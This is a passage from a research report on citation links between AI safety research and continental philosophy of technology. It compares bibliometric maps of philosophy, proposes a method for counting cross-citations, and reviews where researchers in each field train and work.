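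The articles may still be in the data without forming their own cluster. Noichl warned that a subject may be too small or too loose to form a cluster at his settings, and the minimum of 300 articles is high for a field with few journals. *Philosophy & Technology* began only in 2011, so its articles had little time to collect the four citations they needed. Most qualifying articles probably ended up in larger clusters, with studies of Heidegger in the continental cluster and work on engineers' duties in applied ethics. *Science and Engineering Ethics*, for instance, is among the leading journals of the environmental ethics cluster.

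The method would also hide the isolation of a small field. UMAP gives every article 50 neighbours, even if only a few resemble it, so a group of 40 articles that cited only one another would still be linked to articles outside the group. A smaller minimum cluster size might show philosophy of technology as its own cluster. Noichl produced a finer version with 170 clusters to study the share of women in each field, but his summary does not name the clusters. He published his code, so anyone with access to Web of Science could run it again with other settings.

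### Three other maps

Andrew Higgins and Brittany Smith seem to contradict Noichl directly. In *A Citation Based View of the Ontology Community in Philosophy* (2013), they reported that fewer than ten of 66,146 citations ran between analytic and continental authors in ontology, the study of what exists. They used Google Scholar to collect citations to the 2,260 papers that PhilPapers listed under "Objects", a category covering things such as numbers, persons and material bodies. They then drew a network linking each author to the authors they cited.

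The gap is much less striking given how few continental authors were in the sample. The first version of the network had a critical theory cluster, but it came from a single book that the category's editor then removed as misfiled. That left Emmanuel Levinas as the only major continental author. Fewer than ten citations could therefore be close to what chance would produce, and Higgins and Smith conceded that their result might only reflect a biased sample. Heidegger wrote a great deal about ontology, but he distinguished Being from any particular object, and PhilPapers would probably file most work on him in other categories.

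In a second network, they kept only pairs of authors who had cited each other. They called this "co-citation", though the term usually means something else. The change removed Frege and Russell, who were dead and so could not cite the living authors who cited them. A count of mutual citation between AI safety and continental philosophy of technology would exclude Heidegger, Ellul and Simondon for the same reason.

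The sociologist Kieran Healy's *A Co-Citation Network for Philosophy* (2013) uses co-citation in the normal sense, linking any two works cited by the same article. It draws on articles from four leading general journals, *Noûs*, *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Review*. Healy's poster of the network gives the sample as 2,262 articles from 1993 to mid-2013. He kept only works with at least ten citations, a little over 500. The network centres on Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* and David Lewis's *On the Plurality of Worlds*, with other groups around knowledge, consciousness, free will and Rawls's theory of justice.

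Healy described no continental cluster, and his sample could hardly have produced one. A continental work could enter his network only if authors in the four journals he sampled cited it ten times. He chose those journals because they claim to publish the best work in the field, and he presented the result as a picture of what high-status philosophers in the English-speaking world discuss. Noichl avoided journal rankings because there is some evidence that they favour analytic journals.

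The citation cutoff matters as much as the choice of journals. In Healy's network, ethics and political philosophy are not connected to metaphysics, although all three are mostly analytic. Healy noted that they would connect if he included less-cited works. Higgins and Smith, with almost the same number of papers but no such cutoff, counted hundreds of citations between ontology and fields such as ethics. A gap on a map can therefore come from the cutoff its maker chose.

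The newest map of the whole discipline appears to be in Petrovich and Viola's *Mapping the philosophy and neuroscience nexus through citation analysis* (2024), which studies how philosophers and neuroscientists cite each other. The map groups 231 journals into nine clusters. One is analytic philosophy, with 33 journals including *Mind* and *Noûs*, and none is continental philosophy. This is the opposite of Noichl's result, although both maps use bibliographic coupling on Web of Science data.

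The difference probably comes from mapping journals instead of articles. In Noichl's report, *Philosophical Studies*, which published the special issue on AI safety, is the leading journal in four separate clusters, on knowledge, reference, metaphysics and free will. Noichl's method separates articles on these subjects because their reference lists differ. A map of journals has to give *Philosophical Studies* a single position, and other general analytic journals fall beside it because they publish a similar mixture of subjects. Continental philosophy may instead have been split up, since its articles are spread over journals of sociology, literary theory and phenomenology. Petrovich and Viola would have left out some of these journals, which Web of Science does not class as philosophy.

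Petrovich and Viola cautioned against taking their cluster labels too literally. Their "logic" cluster, for example, includes the *European Journal of Philosophy*, a general journal. Their philosophy of mind cluster includes *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, whose title combines a continental tradition with empirical psychology.

| Map | Sample | Each point is | Continental philosophy | Analytic philosophy |
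|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noichl | 68,152 articles | an article | one cluster | several clusters |
| Higgins and Smith | 2,260 papers on objects | an author | one major author | nearly the whole map |
| Healy | 2,262 articles in four journals | a cited work | no cluster reported | several clusters |
| Petrovich and Viola | 231 journals | a journal | no cluster | one cluster of 33 journals |

Noichl's map is the most relevant of the four to continental philosophy because only his sample was broad enough to include much of it, and he reported where it appears on the map.

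### The Stanford Encyclopedia count

In *The 376 Most-Cited Contemporary Authors in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) searched about 208,000 bibliographic entries and counted how many of the encyclopedia's main articles cite each author born in 1900 or later. David Lewis came first, with 307 articles. Michel Foucault, with 44, tied for 187th place with eight others.

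Schwitzgebel described the ranking as a rough measure of current influence in "mainstream Anglophone philosophy". To show how particular that culture is, he gave the example of Foucault, whom mainstream English-speaking philosophers rarely cite despite his enormous influence in other parts of the university. Jürgen Habermas ranked above Foucault with 62 points, and Jean-Paul Sartre had 48. Many other continental authors fell short of the 30 points needed to make the list. In the comments, Schwitzgebel gave rough counts of 29 for Merleau-Ponty, 27 for Derrida, 24 for Adorno and 15 for Deleuze.

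None of the philosophers of technology discussed in earlier sections and born after 1900, from Ellul to Hui, is on the list. Heidegger, born in 1889, was too old to qualify. Bostrom is missing too, so the list does not show AI safety's best-known writers ranking above those of continental philosophy of technology. Unlike continental philosophy of technology, however, AI safety has allies on the list. David Chalmers (117), John Hawthorne (97), Peter Railton (49) and Herman Cappelen (31) have all contributed to it, though they almost certainly owe their places to other work.

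Schwitzgebel's ranking depends on the counting method and on which subjects the encyclopedia covers. A reader pointed to another project that counts how often the encyclopedia's articles mention a name. That project ranks Heidegger and Wittgenstein above Quine and Kripke, though Foucault still ranks low. Schwitzgebel replied that counting names is unreliable for common ones such as Lewis. But his own method favors authors cited in many articles over authors discussed at length in a few, and articles on Heidegger or phenomenology are likely to discuss authors at length. The ranking shows which authors a particular community cites across many topics, but it does not measure whether continental philosophers cite that community.

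### Books, languages and rarely cited papers

Web of Science records journal articles and some book chapters, but not books. Petrovich and Viola found that 32% of the citations in the philosophy journals they studied point to another item in the database, compared with 87% in neuroscience, and they named books as a main cause.

Missing books do only limited damage to bibliographic coupling, because two articles that both cite *Being and Time* are linked even though the book has no record of its own. Noichl made this point when Daily Nous readers complained about the missing books, and he doubted that adding them would change the map drastically. But the database still lacks the sources that the books themselves cite. One Daily Nous reader mentioned a 1998 study by Cullars, which found that 70% of the citations in a sample of philosophy books went to other books and only 10% to articles. When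 philosophers mostly write and cite books, much of the exchange between them is missing from the database. Some people had suggested to Noichl that this was why continental philosophy looked so small on his earlier map. He thought readers should be cautious about the apparent size of any cluster, since dense ones take up less room.

Noichl described his sample as almost entirely English-language philosophy. His supplementary report shows that the sample underrepresents the *Revue philosophique de la France et de l'étranger*, a leading French journal. Petrovich and Viola excluded the same journal because fewer than 10% of its citations lead to anything in the database. This threshold makes it harder to include journals whose authors cite mostly books or work in other languages. Neither map can show how far apart the two traditions are in France, Germany or Italy.

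Language also affects how sources are matched. In Noichl's Kant cluster, *Being and Time* and *Sein und Zeit* are separate entries among the most cited works, so an author who cites Heidegger in German and one who cites him in English seem to have no source in common. Different editions cause the same problem, and *Imagined Communities* appears in the continental list under both 1983 and 1991. Healy corrected such errors by hand in his much smaller sample, merging three versions of *Naming and Necessity* and reassigning twelve citations that credited the book to Christine Korsgaard. That would be impractical for 159,647 sources, and these errors are probably worst for authors read in several languages.

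The citation threshold removes new and little-read work. Noichl defended it as a way of letting philosophers' own judgements decide what counts, but he recognised that it also reproduces their habits of exclusion. It removes some of the most useful cases for studying contact between two small literatures. An article that draws on both Heidegger and Bostrom would need four citations to enter the sample, and then at least three sources in common with other articles there. Even then, hDBSCAN might classify it as noise because it would lie between two dense groups.

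## Whether AI safety and continental philosophy of technology cite each other

As of October 2026, seven searches of arXiv and the wider web had found no count of citations between AI safety and continental philosophy of technology in either direction, only studies of neighbouring subjects. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) measured the output of AI safety research alone, and found significant growth since 2015 and a severe lack of work on concrete policies. Cline, Ball and colleagues applied natural-language processing to the teaching of AI ethics, and Petrovich and Viola counted citations between philosophy and neuroscience.

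Figures for other pairs of literatures can't replace the missing figures for this pair. Even if 60% of safety papers never refer to AI ethics, a much closer field, the share that ignore Heidegger's successors could be lower, because a safety paper can cite them without mentioning AI ethics.

Babette Babich comes closest to making a claim about frequency in *Heidegger's Questioning After Technology*, where she says that philosophers of technology increasingly set Heidegger aside as they turn to AI, and that counts of words or citations bear this out. She is writing about Heidegger's place in the philosophy of technology, not in AI safety, but if philosophers of technology cite him less, a search for his name alone would miss much of their current work. One of her examples is Hui, who she says uses the title of Heidegger's essay in his own books and then moves on to other topics, such as China.

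### A check of reference lists by hand

A few recent works can show how the two literatures cite each other, but not how often. In works on AI safety, the names to look for are Heidegger, Ellul, Günther Anders (a German philosopher who wrote about machines making people obsolete), Simondon, Stiegler, Feenberg, Ihde, Verbeek and Hui. In continental works on AI, they are Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Amodei and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who thinks machines should remain uncertain about what people want.

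Three of the works below are about AI safety or alignment: the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote for governments; Roytburg and Miller's study of collaboration; and *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of 94 alignment papers. The other two, *The Metaphysics We Train* and *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025), apply Heidegger to machine learning.

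| Work | Part searched | Names found | Related citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | references 62 to 153 | none of the nine | none |
| Roytburg and Miller | all 58 references | none of the nine | an article on Foucault and technology, in passing |
| Smart and colleagues | introduction, methods and findings | none of the nine | anthropologists and analytic philosophers |
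| *The Metaphysics We Train* | introduction to analysis of the transformer | none of the four | a paper led by Chris Olah, in passing |
| *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* | section on philosophical critiques | none of the four | Hubert Dreyfus, substantively |

The 92 entries from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concern training methods, AI agents, everyday uses and errors. Some deal with Stiegler's subject, the knowledge people lose when they hand it over to machines. One is an experiment on how generative AI can harm learning in high school mathematics, and two are about people relying too much on language models. Safety researchers therefore have their own experimental literature on this question and can discuss it at length without drawing on Stiegler.

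Smart and colleagues drew on philosophy, sociology and anthropology to write their questions about what alignment researchers mean by "values". They found that 79% of the papers they reviewed never define values, 82% treat people's preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% rely on maximising utility, a single score for how good an outcome is. To criticise this approach, they rely mainly on the anthropologists David Graeber and Clifford Geertz. In *The Metaphysics We Train*, the data scientist Heman Shakeri makes a closely related complaint, that machine learning forces everything that matters onto one scale, but he draws on Heidegger instead.

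The four-name search also misses a connection in Shakeri's paper. Shakeri cites Olah and colleagues (2020) in passing for the observation that features in a neural network emerge during training and nobody designs them. Olah is the second author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the search would count Shakeri's paper as having no contact with AI safety.

The paper on hallucination, a language model's habit of inventing facts, makes substantive use of Heidegger. It argues that meaning arises within a web of relations shaped by time, mood and care, and that a language model's inventions follow from its design because it reproduces those relations in text without the life behind them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites several technical papers on hallucination, including one by OpenAI researchers that looks for statistical causes. Neither side appears to address the other's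 explanation.

Other recent continental work on AI seems to argue with people outside AI safety. Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, defends her use of Kant against Shane Denson, who had proposed Sartre's phenomenology instead and raised an objection from the analytic philosopher Donald Davidson. Capra (2026), in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI*, discusses alienation and the authorship of text written with AI. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, approaches AI through Stiegler and the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Judging by their abstracts and keywords, none of these papers discusses the dangers that safety researchers study, though their reference lists could still include one or two safety authors.

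Some philosophy of technology takes up the idea of alignment but may not name the researchers who work on it. *ChatGPT towards AI subjectivity* appeared in *AI & Society*. Its author announced it on the Effective Altruism Forum, which many safety researchers read, as a continental approach that recasts the alignment problem as "mutual alignment". *After Alignment*, a lecture from Antikythera, a think tank on the philosophy of computation, also uses the term in its title. The lecture presents its philosophy of technology as an inversion of Heidegger's, because it treats computation as the source of new knowledge, such as the idea of climate change. The article engages substantively with a safety concept and the lecture with Heidegger's position, but a search for Bostrom or Yudkowsky might find neither work.

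### What a zero can prove

None of the nine names appeared in the three safety works, but three works are far too few to draw conclusions about the field, and they are not a random sample. Finding none of the names in a random sample would be evidence about the field, and its strength would be easy to calculate.

Suppose that a share *p* of all safety papers cite at least one continental philosopher of technology. The chance that a randomly chosen paper does not is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them all lack such a citation is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a run of zeros would have only a 5% chance of happening:

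(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If none of 60 randomly chosen safety papers cites a continental philosopher, the 95% upper bound on the share that do is about 3/60, or 5% (4.9% by the full calculation). In a collection the size of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 1,780 safety papers, 5% would be 89 papers, so there could still be a good deal of contact. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 300 random papers with no such citation. With only ten papers, the bound is about 26% (the 3/n shortcut is less accurate for small samples and gives 30%), and a sample of ten would contain no such citation 60% of the time even if one paper in twenty cited a continental philosopher.

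The rule of three works only if every paper had the same chance of being selected, which isn't true of a hand-picked list. General reports on AI safety are easy to find and mostly cite technical work, so a list of them probably makes the field look more closed than it is. A list of philosophical critiques would make it look more open than it is. Smart and colleagues' 94 papers aren't a random sample either. Smart and colleagues started from four well-known papers, found 576 that cite them, sorted those by citation count and kept the ones that were really about values. Even if none of the 94 cited Heidegger, it would be wrong to conclude that fewer than 3.2% of alignment papers do.

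The 92 entries from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* count as one observation, not 92, because the claim is about papers and the entries all come from a single report. Neighbouring entries also tend to cover the same topic, and a run of entries on training language models would be unlikely to include Simondon.

Even one citation between the fields proves that the share of papers with such citations is above zero, whoever chose the paper. Shakeri's citation of Olah, for example, shows that at least one Heideggerian cites a safety researcher. A hand-picked list is therefore useful for finding these citations but not for showing that they are rare.

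### Indirect routes

Continental thought could reach AI safety through a third literature, most likely AI ethics. As a small example, Roytburg and Miller cite Michael Behrent's article *Foucault and Technology* (2013) for the link to critical theory, and an article on posthumanism by Nath and Manna from *AI & Society* for science and technology studies. Their 58 references also include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book co-written by Yudkowsky, so a citation index would record Behrent and Bostrom as co-cited. The paper itself takes nothing from Foucault, though a safety researcher who followed up the Behrent reference would learn something about him.

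Continental thought can reach AI safety through AI ethics only if safety researchers read AI ethics and AI ethics contains continental thought. The first condition is met only weakly, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that most safety papers that mention AI ethics do so only in passing.

Evidence on the second link is older and no stronger. *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) covers the AI ethics conference's papers from 2018 to 2021 and the works that directly cite them or that they cite. It uses an algorithm to divide this network into communities whose members cite one another more than they cite outsiders, and names each community after the titles in it. None of the ten largest is critical theory. Most are technical subjects, such as explainability or bias in computer vision. Continental work could be inside the largest non-technical one, which combines social science, ethics and accountability.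 The study classed 11.3% of the conference's papers as philosophy of any kind. In a survey, some of the conference's members wanted more attention to power and capitalism, but only 60 of the 918 people invited responded.

*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) reports a manual review of papers from FAccT and AIES. Most of the papers addressed harms to marginalised groups only implicitly or not at all, and the field engaged little with non-standard perspectives. The review didn't measure continental influence, but papers about oppression are probably the most likely to cite Foucault, so the findings suggest that the second link is also narrow.

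Indirect citation links are easy to overrate because they multiply quickly. Suppose 40% of safety papers cite three AI ethics papers each, and 5% of AI ethics papers cite a continental thinker. The chance that at least one of three ethics papers does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Nearly 6% of safety papers would then be two citations away from a continental thinker, even if no safety researcher had read any continental philosophy. With a third step, the figure would be much larger and even less meaningful.

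Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who used Heidegger to criticise AI from the 1960s on, is a more direct link between the two fields. Both Heideggerian papers in the table build on him. He argued that people understand a situation through a background of bodily and practical know-how that no list of rules can capture. Shakeri accepts that Dreyfus often doubted that the engineering would work, and that history proved him partly wrong. Shakeri also grants that deep learning has escaped the problem with rules, but argues that it has another problem because it treats whatever can be optimised as all there is. Safety researchers who remember Dreyfus for doubting that computers would beat chess champions may see little reason to read him, or Heidegger through him. Still, a safety paper is far more likely to cite him than Simondon, and he is not among the nine names.

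The two literatures also cite some of the same contemporary philosophers. The paper on hallucination cites a 2024 work by Raphaël Millière on the philosophy of AI, and Smart and colleagues cite a 2025 work of his for the claim that current alignment methods give models only shallow dispositions. A count of shared cited authors would connect the two papers, but bibliographic coupling would not, because the works are different. Smart and colleagues also cite *The Blind Spot* (2024), by Adam Frank, Marcelo Gleiser and Evan Thompson, which draws heavily on Husserl's criticism of modern science. A search for Heidegger's name would miss this indirect link to phenomenology.

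Reference works could also link the two fields. One of the most obvious, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, lists the philosophical fields that have contributed to debates about AI, but includes neither continental philosophy nor the philosophy of technology. It names philosophy of mind and normative ethics as the first contributors, later joined by metaethics, philosophy of science, epistemology, philosophy of language and political philosophy.

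### How to make the missing count

A proper count of citations between the two fields needs a collection of works from each, a list of names, a rule for matching them, and an estimate of how many citations to expect by chance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have already done most of the work of collecting AI safety papers. They published their annotated collection and code, and found the full text of all but 19 of their 3,555 safety and ethics papers. A researcher could therefore extract reference lists from the papers and avoid the gaps in citation indexes. *Four Years of FAccT* had to use two incomplete citation databases to check that neither one's gaps had produced its result. Forum posts and the AI safety articles in philosophy journals should form separate groups, so that a high citation rate in one group does not hide a low rate in another.

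*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reviews what philosophers say about AI agents, and its search method is a model for collecting continental work. The reviewers searched PhilPapers on October 1, 2026 and found 140 papers on AI agents. Of these, 46 were about ethics, and 33 remained after they removed papers with little substantial discussion of the subject. Anyone can repeat the search, since the string and the filters are public. But the reviewers kept only published work by credentialed philosophers. Here that filter would remove *The Metaphysics We Train*, a preprint by a data scientist, and the Simondon paper from the computer science workshop in Pisa. A continental collection should admit works by subject, whatever the author's department.

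The names should be split into a narrow list of the nine philosophers of technology and a wide list that adds Dreyfus, Marcuse, Foucault, Derrida, Husserl and others whom continental writers on technology often use. Reporting results for both would show how much of any contact is with continental philosophy in general. On the safety side, four names are too few, as the Olah citation shows. It would be better to count references to any work in the safety collection and to a short list of books such as *Superintelligence*.

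Matching by surname alone would produce false matches. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) cites a "Hui", but this is F. Hui, a co-author of the 2017 paper on a program that taught itself to play Go. (The article does connect AI safety with analytic ethics, citing a paper co-written by Yudkowsky alongside classics of that tradition.) A loose search for "Anders" would find T. Anderson in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and in running text it would find Anders Sandberg, a well-known researcher on existential risk. "Russell" could be Bertrand or Stuart, and even a citation of Stuart Russell may not show an interest in safety, because his textbook with Peter Norvig is a standard reference for AI in general. The rule should require a surname, an initial and a title from a prepared list that includes translations.

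Readers would then have to decide whether each citation is passing or substantive. They could adapt Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's four-point engagement scale, counting a citation as passing (2) if the work names the other field without discussing its positions and as substantive (3 or 4) if it discusses them. They should separately mark whether the citation is hostile. *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas. The Case of Analytic Philosophy* (2018) describes a 2014 study by Sula and Miller, who classified citations in four humanities journals by tone and found philosophy the most negative.

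Such judgements are less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85% between their readers, but the 15 questions in their table average about 70%. On whether a paper defines "value", the source of the 79% figure, readers agreed 75% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22. On which humans' values a paper refers to, they agreed 87% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was zero. This happens when nearly every answer is the same, because readers can agree often just by giving the usual answer. Citations of Heidegger in safety papers will be rare, so nearly every answer will be "no", and readers should agree on the rules using known examples before they start.

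The chance baseline should allow for how small continental philosophy of technology is. One simple version is:

expected citations = references from safety papers to any philosophy × share of all philosophy references that go to continental philosophy of technology

Suppose safety papers contain 1,500 references to philosophy, and 4% of references in philosophy as a whole go to continental philosophy of technology. If safety authors chose philosophers without regard to tradition, they would cite it about 60 times. If they actually cited it 15 times, that would be a quarter of the expected number. If they cited it 55 times, the field's small size would explain most of the apparent neglect. The 4% would have to come from a source that covers books, for the reasons given in the discussion of citation maps. A second baseline could be a similarly sized branch of analytic philosophy with no obvious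 connection to AI, such as the philosophy of law. If safety papers rarely cite that either, the gap would have little to do with the continental tradition.

The count should separate papers by topic. Safety and ethics papers that engage with each other do so mostly on questions of values, and any citations of continental philosophers will probably cluster there too. Finding none in robustness papers would therefore be no surprise. If a random sample of 300 value alignment papers contained none, the true share of value alignment papers citing continental philosophers would probably be at most about 1%.

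## Where the two groups are trained and employed

Researchers learn what to cite partly from their teachers and colleagues, so the two literatures could stay apart simply because their authors study and work in different places. AI safety researchers mostly work in computer science departments, AI companies and non-profit institutes, with a smaller number in philosophy departments. Continental writers on technology are harder to locate because they work in many kinds of departments. Some teach in philosophy departments known for continental work, some work in media studies, literature or sociology, and some teach philosophy to engineers at technical universities. No survey covers all of these places, and existing surveys cover English-speaking philosophy departments much better than anywhere else.

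### Universities and companies in AI safety

The most detailed picture of the AI safety side is a co-authorship network that social science PhD students built from 200 papers published between 2015 and 2025. They chose the papers by hand, starting from landmark works, and checked their selection against four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. The papers have 1,815 authors from 363 institutions.

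To measure how strongly two institutions collaborate on a paper, the students used this formula:

weight of the link = ln(1 + authors from A × authors from B)

If ten authors split five and five between two institutions, the link between the institutions has a weight of ln 26, or about 3.3. If nine work at one and one at the other, the weight is ln 10, or about 2.3. A paper whose authors all work at one company adds no link, even if it is widely read.

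On this measure, elite universities are the most central institutions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of the papers than any university but rank much lower, and the students call them insular. Companies still collaborate with universities and non-profits. More than 95% of the institutions belong to a single connected network, and institutions of the same type hardly favour one another, with a Newman's coefficient of 0.087, close to random mixing.

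Fewer than 10% of the authors list different employers on different papers, but they make up over 60% of the quarter of authors who lie most often on the shortest paths between others. Most of them moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Part of this pattern probably arises because people with more papers have more chances both to change employer and to connect others.

Readers of the students' post doubted that universities are as central as they look. Fellowship programmes such as MATS use mentors from other institutions, and fellows may list the university where they are enrolled as their affiliation. One reader estimated that MATS alone had produced about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection, and expected that adding similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. The students agreed that this could distort their results and said they would check.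 They do not appear to have published a final version.

Even if the result holds, it is weak evidence about contact with philosophy, because the network records universities, not departments. A computer scientist and a philosopher at Oxford both count as Oxford.

### How philosophy doctoral programmes divide

In a 2022 paper in *Metaphilosophy*, Pablo Contreras Kallens, Daniel Hicks and Carolyn Dicey Jennings looked for the analytic–continental divide among philosophy doctoral programmes. According to Daily Nous, they compared 127 programmes using records from Academic Philosophy Data and Analysis (APDA), a project that surveys philosophy PhDs and tracks their jobs. They profiled each programme by its graduates' specialisms and the keywords that students and graduates chose to describe it.

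The study measured the distance between two programmes as 1 minus the correlation between their profiles, known as the correlation distance. This is 0 for programmes with the same strengths and weaknesses, 1 for those with unrelated profiles, and 2 for those with opposite profiles. Software then sorted the 127 programmes into groups, trying every number of groups from two to ten, and two or three fitted best.

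With two groups, 87 programmes fell on one side, where respondents picked keywords such as "analytic", "mind" and "logic". The other 40 fell on the side of "continental", "phenomenology", "critical theory" and "German". With three groups, 15 of the 87 split off to form a philosophy of science group. Those 15 resemble one another closely and overlap very little with the rest, which is why three groups fit better than two on at least one measure. They score 2.18 on the keyword "biology", whereas the remaining 72 analytic programmes score only 0.43 on "analytic", their strongest trait. (The scores appear to show how far a group lies from the average programme. A group with more than half the programmes largely sets that average, so its own scores are bound to be low.)

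Hicks, posting on Twitter as "Dan but with zombies" (2022), said the three-way split was only slightly better than the two-way one. He reported that sorting the programmes into six groups produced a "random cluster" whose members had nothing in common, and warned that people can read too much into clusters, including those in the two-way and three-way splits.

Contreras Kallens, Hicks and Jennings argue that a three-way split should replace the old analytic–continental divide. But all 15 philosophy of science programmes came from the analytic side and the group of 40 continental programmes did not change, so the split adds a second boundary without weakening the first. The considerable overlap between the two sides is a better reason to doubt the divide. It exists partly because some programmes teach the history of philosophy or deliberately include both traditions.

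The group of 40 is also mixed, as only 15 of its programmes are continental in the narrow sense. Another 17, often at religious universities, concentrate on the history of philosophy, and eight on applied ethics, feminism and bioethics. A graduate of one of those eight might well go into AI ethics without having read Heidegger.

### Hiring between the groups

None of this shows whether departments hire across the divide. Contreras Kallens and his co-authors had records of which departments hired whose graduates, but used them to identify a set of high-prestige programmes. One method started with New York University (NYU), added the departments where its staff had trained, then those where the staff of the added departments had trained, and continued until no new departments appeared. A second, more mathematical method gave the same 83 programmes.

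They then tested which traits help a graduate get a permanent job. According to Hicks's thread, gender, prestige and country had the clearest effects. Women were 10 to 17 percentage points more likely than men to find a permanent job, and graduates of high-prestige programmes were 7 to 14 points more likely than others. The tests also included the programme's group, but its effect was not among the notable ones.

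That result is compatible with a complete split in hiring. If analytic departments hired only analytic graduates, continental departments hired only continental graduates, and 40% of each group found permanent posts, group membership would make no difference to anyone's chances, even though nobody crossed over. To measure crossing, a researcher would have to count how many hires stay within a group and compare that with the number expected by chance, as with the co-authorship figures for safety and ethics. The researcher would first have to classify departments that hire philosophers but do not train doctoral students, since this study does not assign them to a group.

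More recent placement data also suggest that a continental training does not usually prevent people from finding academic work. Jennings (2026), in *Placement, Program Ratings, Student Comments, and Keywords*, reports that 40% of the 6,314 people who finished doctorates at 149 programmes between 2014 and 2024 have held a permanent academic job. Several departments with a continental reputation have higher rates, including Penn State, Stony Brook, Memphis and Villanova, though Duquesne and the New School do not.

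*American Divide*, a quantitative history of how American philosophers were hired and promoted, provides evidence from an earlier period. It argues that institutions did much to create the division. Philosophy departments in the United States nearly tripled in size after the Second World War, but a small elite of departments dominated the subject. Their hierarchies and informal networks set the boundaries of mainstream philosophy and left out modern European thought. On this account, people sorted themselves into two kinds of department well before AI safety existed, and the citation clusters described earlier partly result from that sorting.

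### How many philosophers call themselves continental

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers which tradition they belong to. Of the 1,785 who completed it, 1,430 chose "analytic", 113 chose "continental", 169 chose another tradition and 73 gave no answer. About 84% of those who answered the question chose "analytic" and 7% chose "continental".

These percentages come from a survey sent to 6,112 permanent and tenure-track staff in the philosophy departments of six English-speaking countries. Elsewhere it went only to philosophers who had published in English, another 1,573 people. Of those contacted, 23% completed it. Just over a thousand respondents worked in the United States, 56 in Germany and 10 in France. The survey left out anyone who teaches continental thought in a department of media studies, literature or sociology.

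The questions could also have discouraged continental philosophers from taking part. The organisers included no questions from non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that enough philosophers would recognise and that worked as multiple choice. They corrected their results for differences in response by gender and specialism, but could not do so for tradition. If continental philosophers were half as likely as others to complete the survey, their true share would be about 12% rather than 7%, still a small minority of the population surveyed.

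Respondents could also say which dead philosophers they would name themselves after. David Lewis was named by 117 respondents, Heidegger by 34, Husserl by 33 and Foucault by 27. Neither Ellul nor Simondon was on the list of choices or among the 60 philosophers named most often.

The organisers had run a smaller survey in 2009, and compared the two surveys using a similar set of about a hundred departments, most of them highly ranked. Among respondents from these departments, the share of continental philosophers fell from 3.8% in 2009 to 1.8% in 2020. The 2020 figure is about 12 of 648 respondents, so the fall may partly reflect who chose to reply, as the organisers caution.

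### Where the two groups share a university

An engineer working on AI and a philosopher who has read Heidegger are most likely to become colleagues at one of the Dutch technical universities. Much of the empirical turn took place there. Kroes worked at Delft, Meijers at Eindhoven and Verbeek for many years at Twente. Philosophers at all three universities teach engineering students.

There is little evidence about contact between the two groups inside these universities. In APDA's 2025 survey, Jennings found three programmes for which at least three people chose the keyword "technology": Eindhoven, Kansas, and the University of Toronto's institute for the history and philosophy of science and technology. No programme met that threshold in 2023. Three people is a very low threshold, and the keyword reflects only how students see their own training. APDA has contacted many universities that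 it does not yet cover, including Delft. Frankfurt, the Free University of Berlin and Panthéon-Sorbonne are also among them, and one would expect to find many more continental philosophers there than in Kansas.

Nobody appears to have counted how often philosophers and AI researchers at Delft or Eindhoven write papers together, though this would not be difficult using their staff pages and publication lists. A fair comparison would be with universities that have an AI group but no philosophers of technology. If joint papers were no more common at Delft than at those universities, sharing a campus would seem to make little difference.

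Such contact can lead to joint papers. Vamplew, a computer scientist, and Mummery, the philosopher who had written on post-metaphysical ethics, were both at Federation University Australia when they published the 2018 article on keeping an AI system's aims separate. The university is small and regional, which may make it easier for people in different departments to meet.

The newest centres draw on a narrower range of philosophy. Weinberg (2026), in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, announced one at the London School of Economics (LSE) and another at Toronto. The LSE's Global Priorities Research Group begins with $5.3 million from Good Ventures, the foundation that has long supplied most of Coefficient Giving's money. The group will mainly do philosophical research on the largest challenges that very powerful AI might bring. It will also study how to weigh the interests of humans, animals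 and perhaps artificial beings, as well as theories of value and rational choice.

The new group, led by Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas, belongs to the LSE's centre for the philosophy of natural and social science. Both leaders come from Oxford, whose Global Priorities Institute was one of the two philosophical centres in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sample of AI safety sources. The group's subject and setting are both analytic, so it will bring AI safety researchers closer to philosophers they already know.

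Toronto is a less settled case because it has both a new initiative on AI and one of the three doctoral programmes that students associate with technology. APDA lists that programme separately from Toronto's philosophy department. It would be worth recording from the start whether the programme's members take part in the initiative.

Some universities connect philosophy students with AI safety through teaching. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) advertises the university's master's courses in the philosophy of AI alongside SAINTS, a doctoral training programme in safe AI. The University of Guelph, in Canada, has a new master's degree in the ethics of AI. A philosopher there says he and his colleagues designed it to place graduates with employers such as companies and governments. Programmes like these could introduce future safety researchers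 to continental thought, depending on who writes the reading lists.

### Philosophers in AI companies

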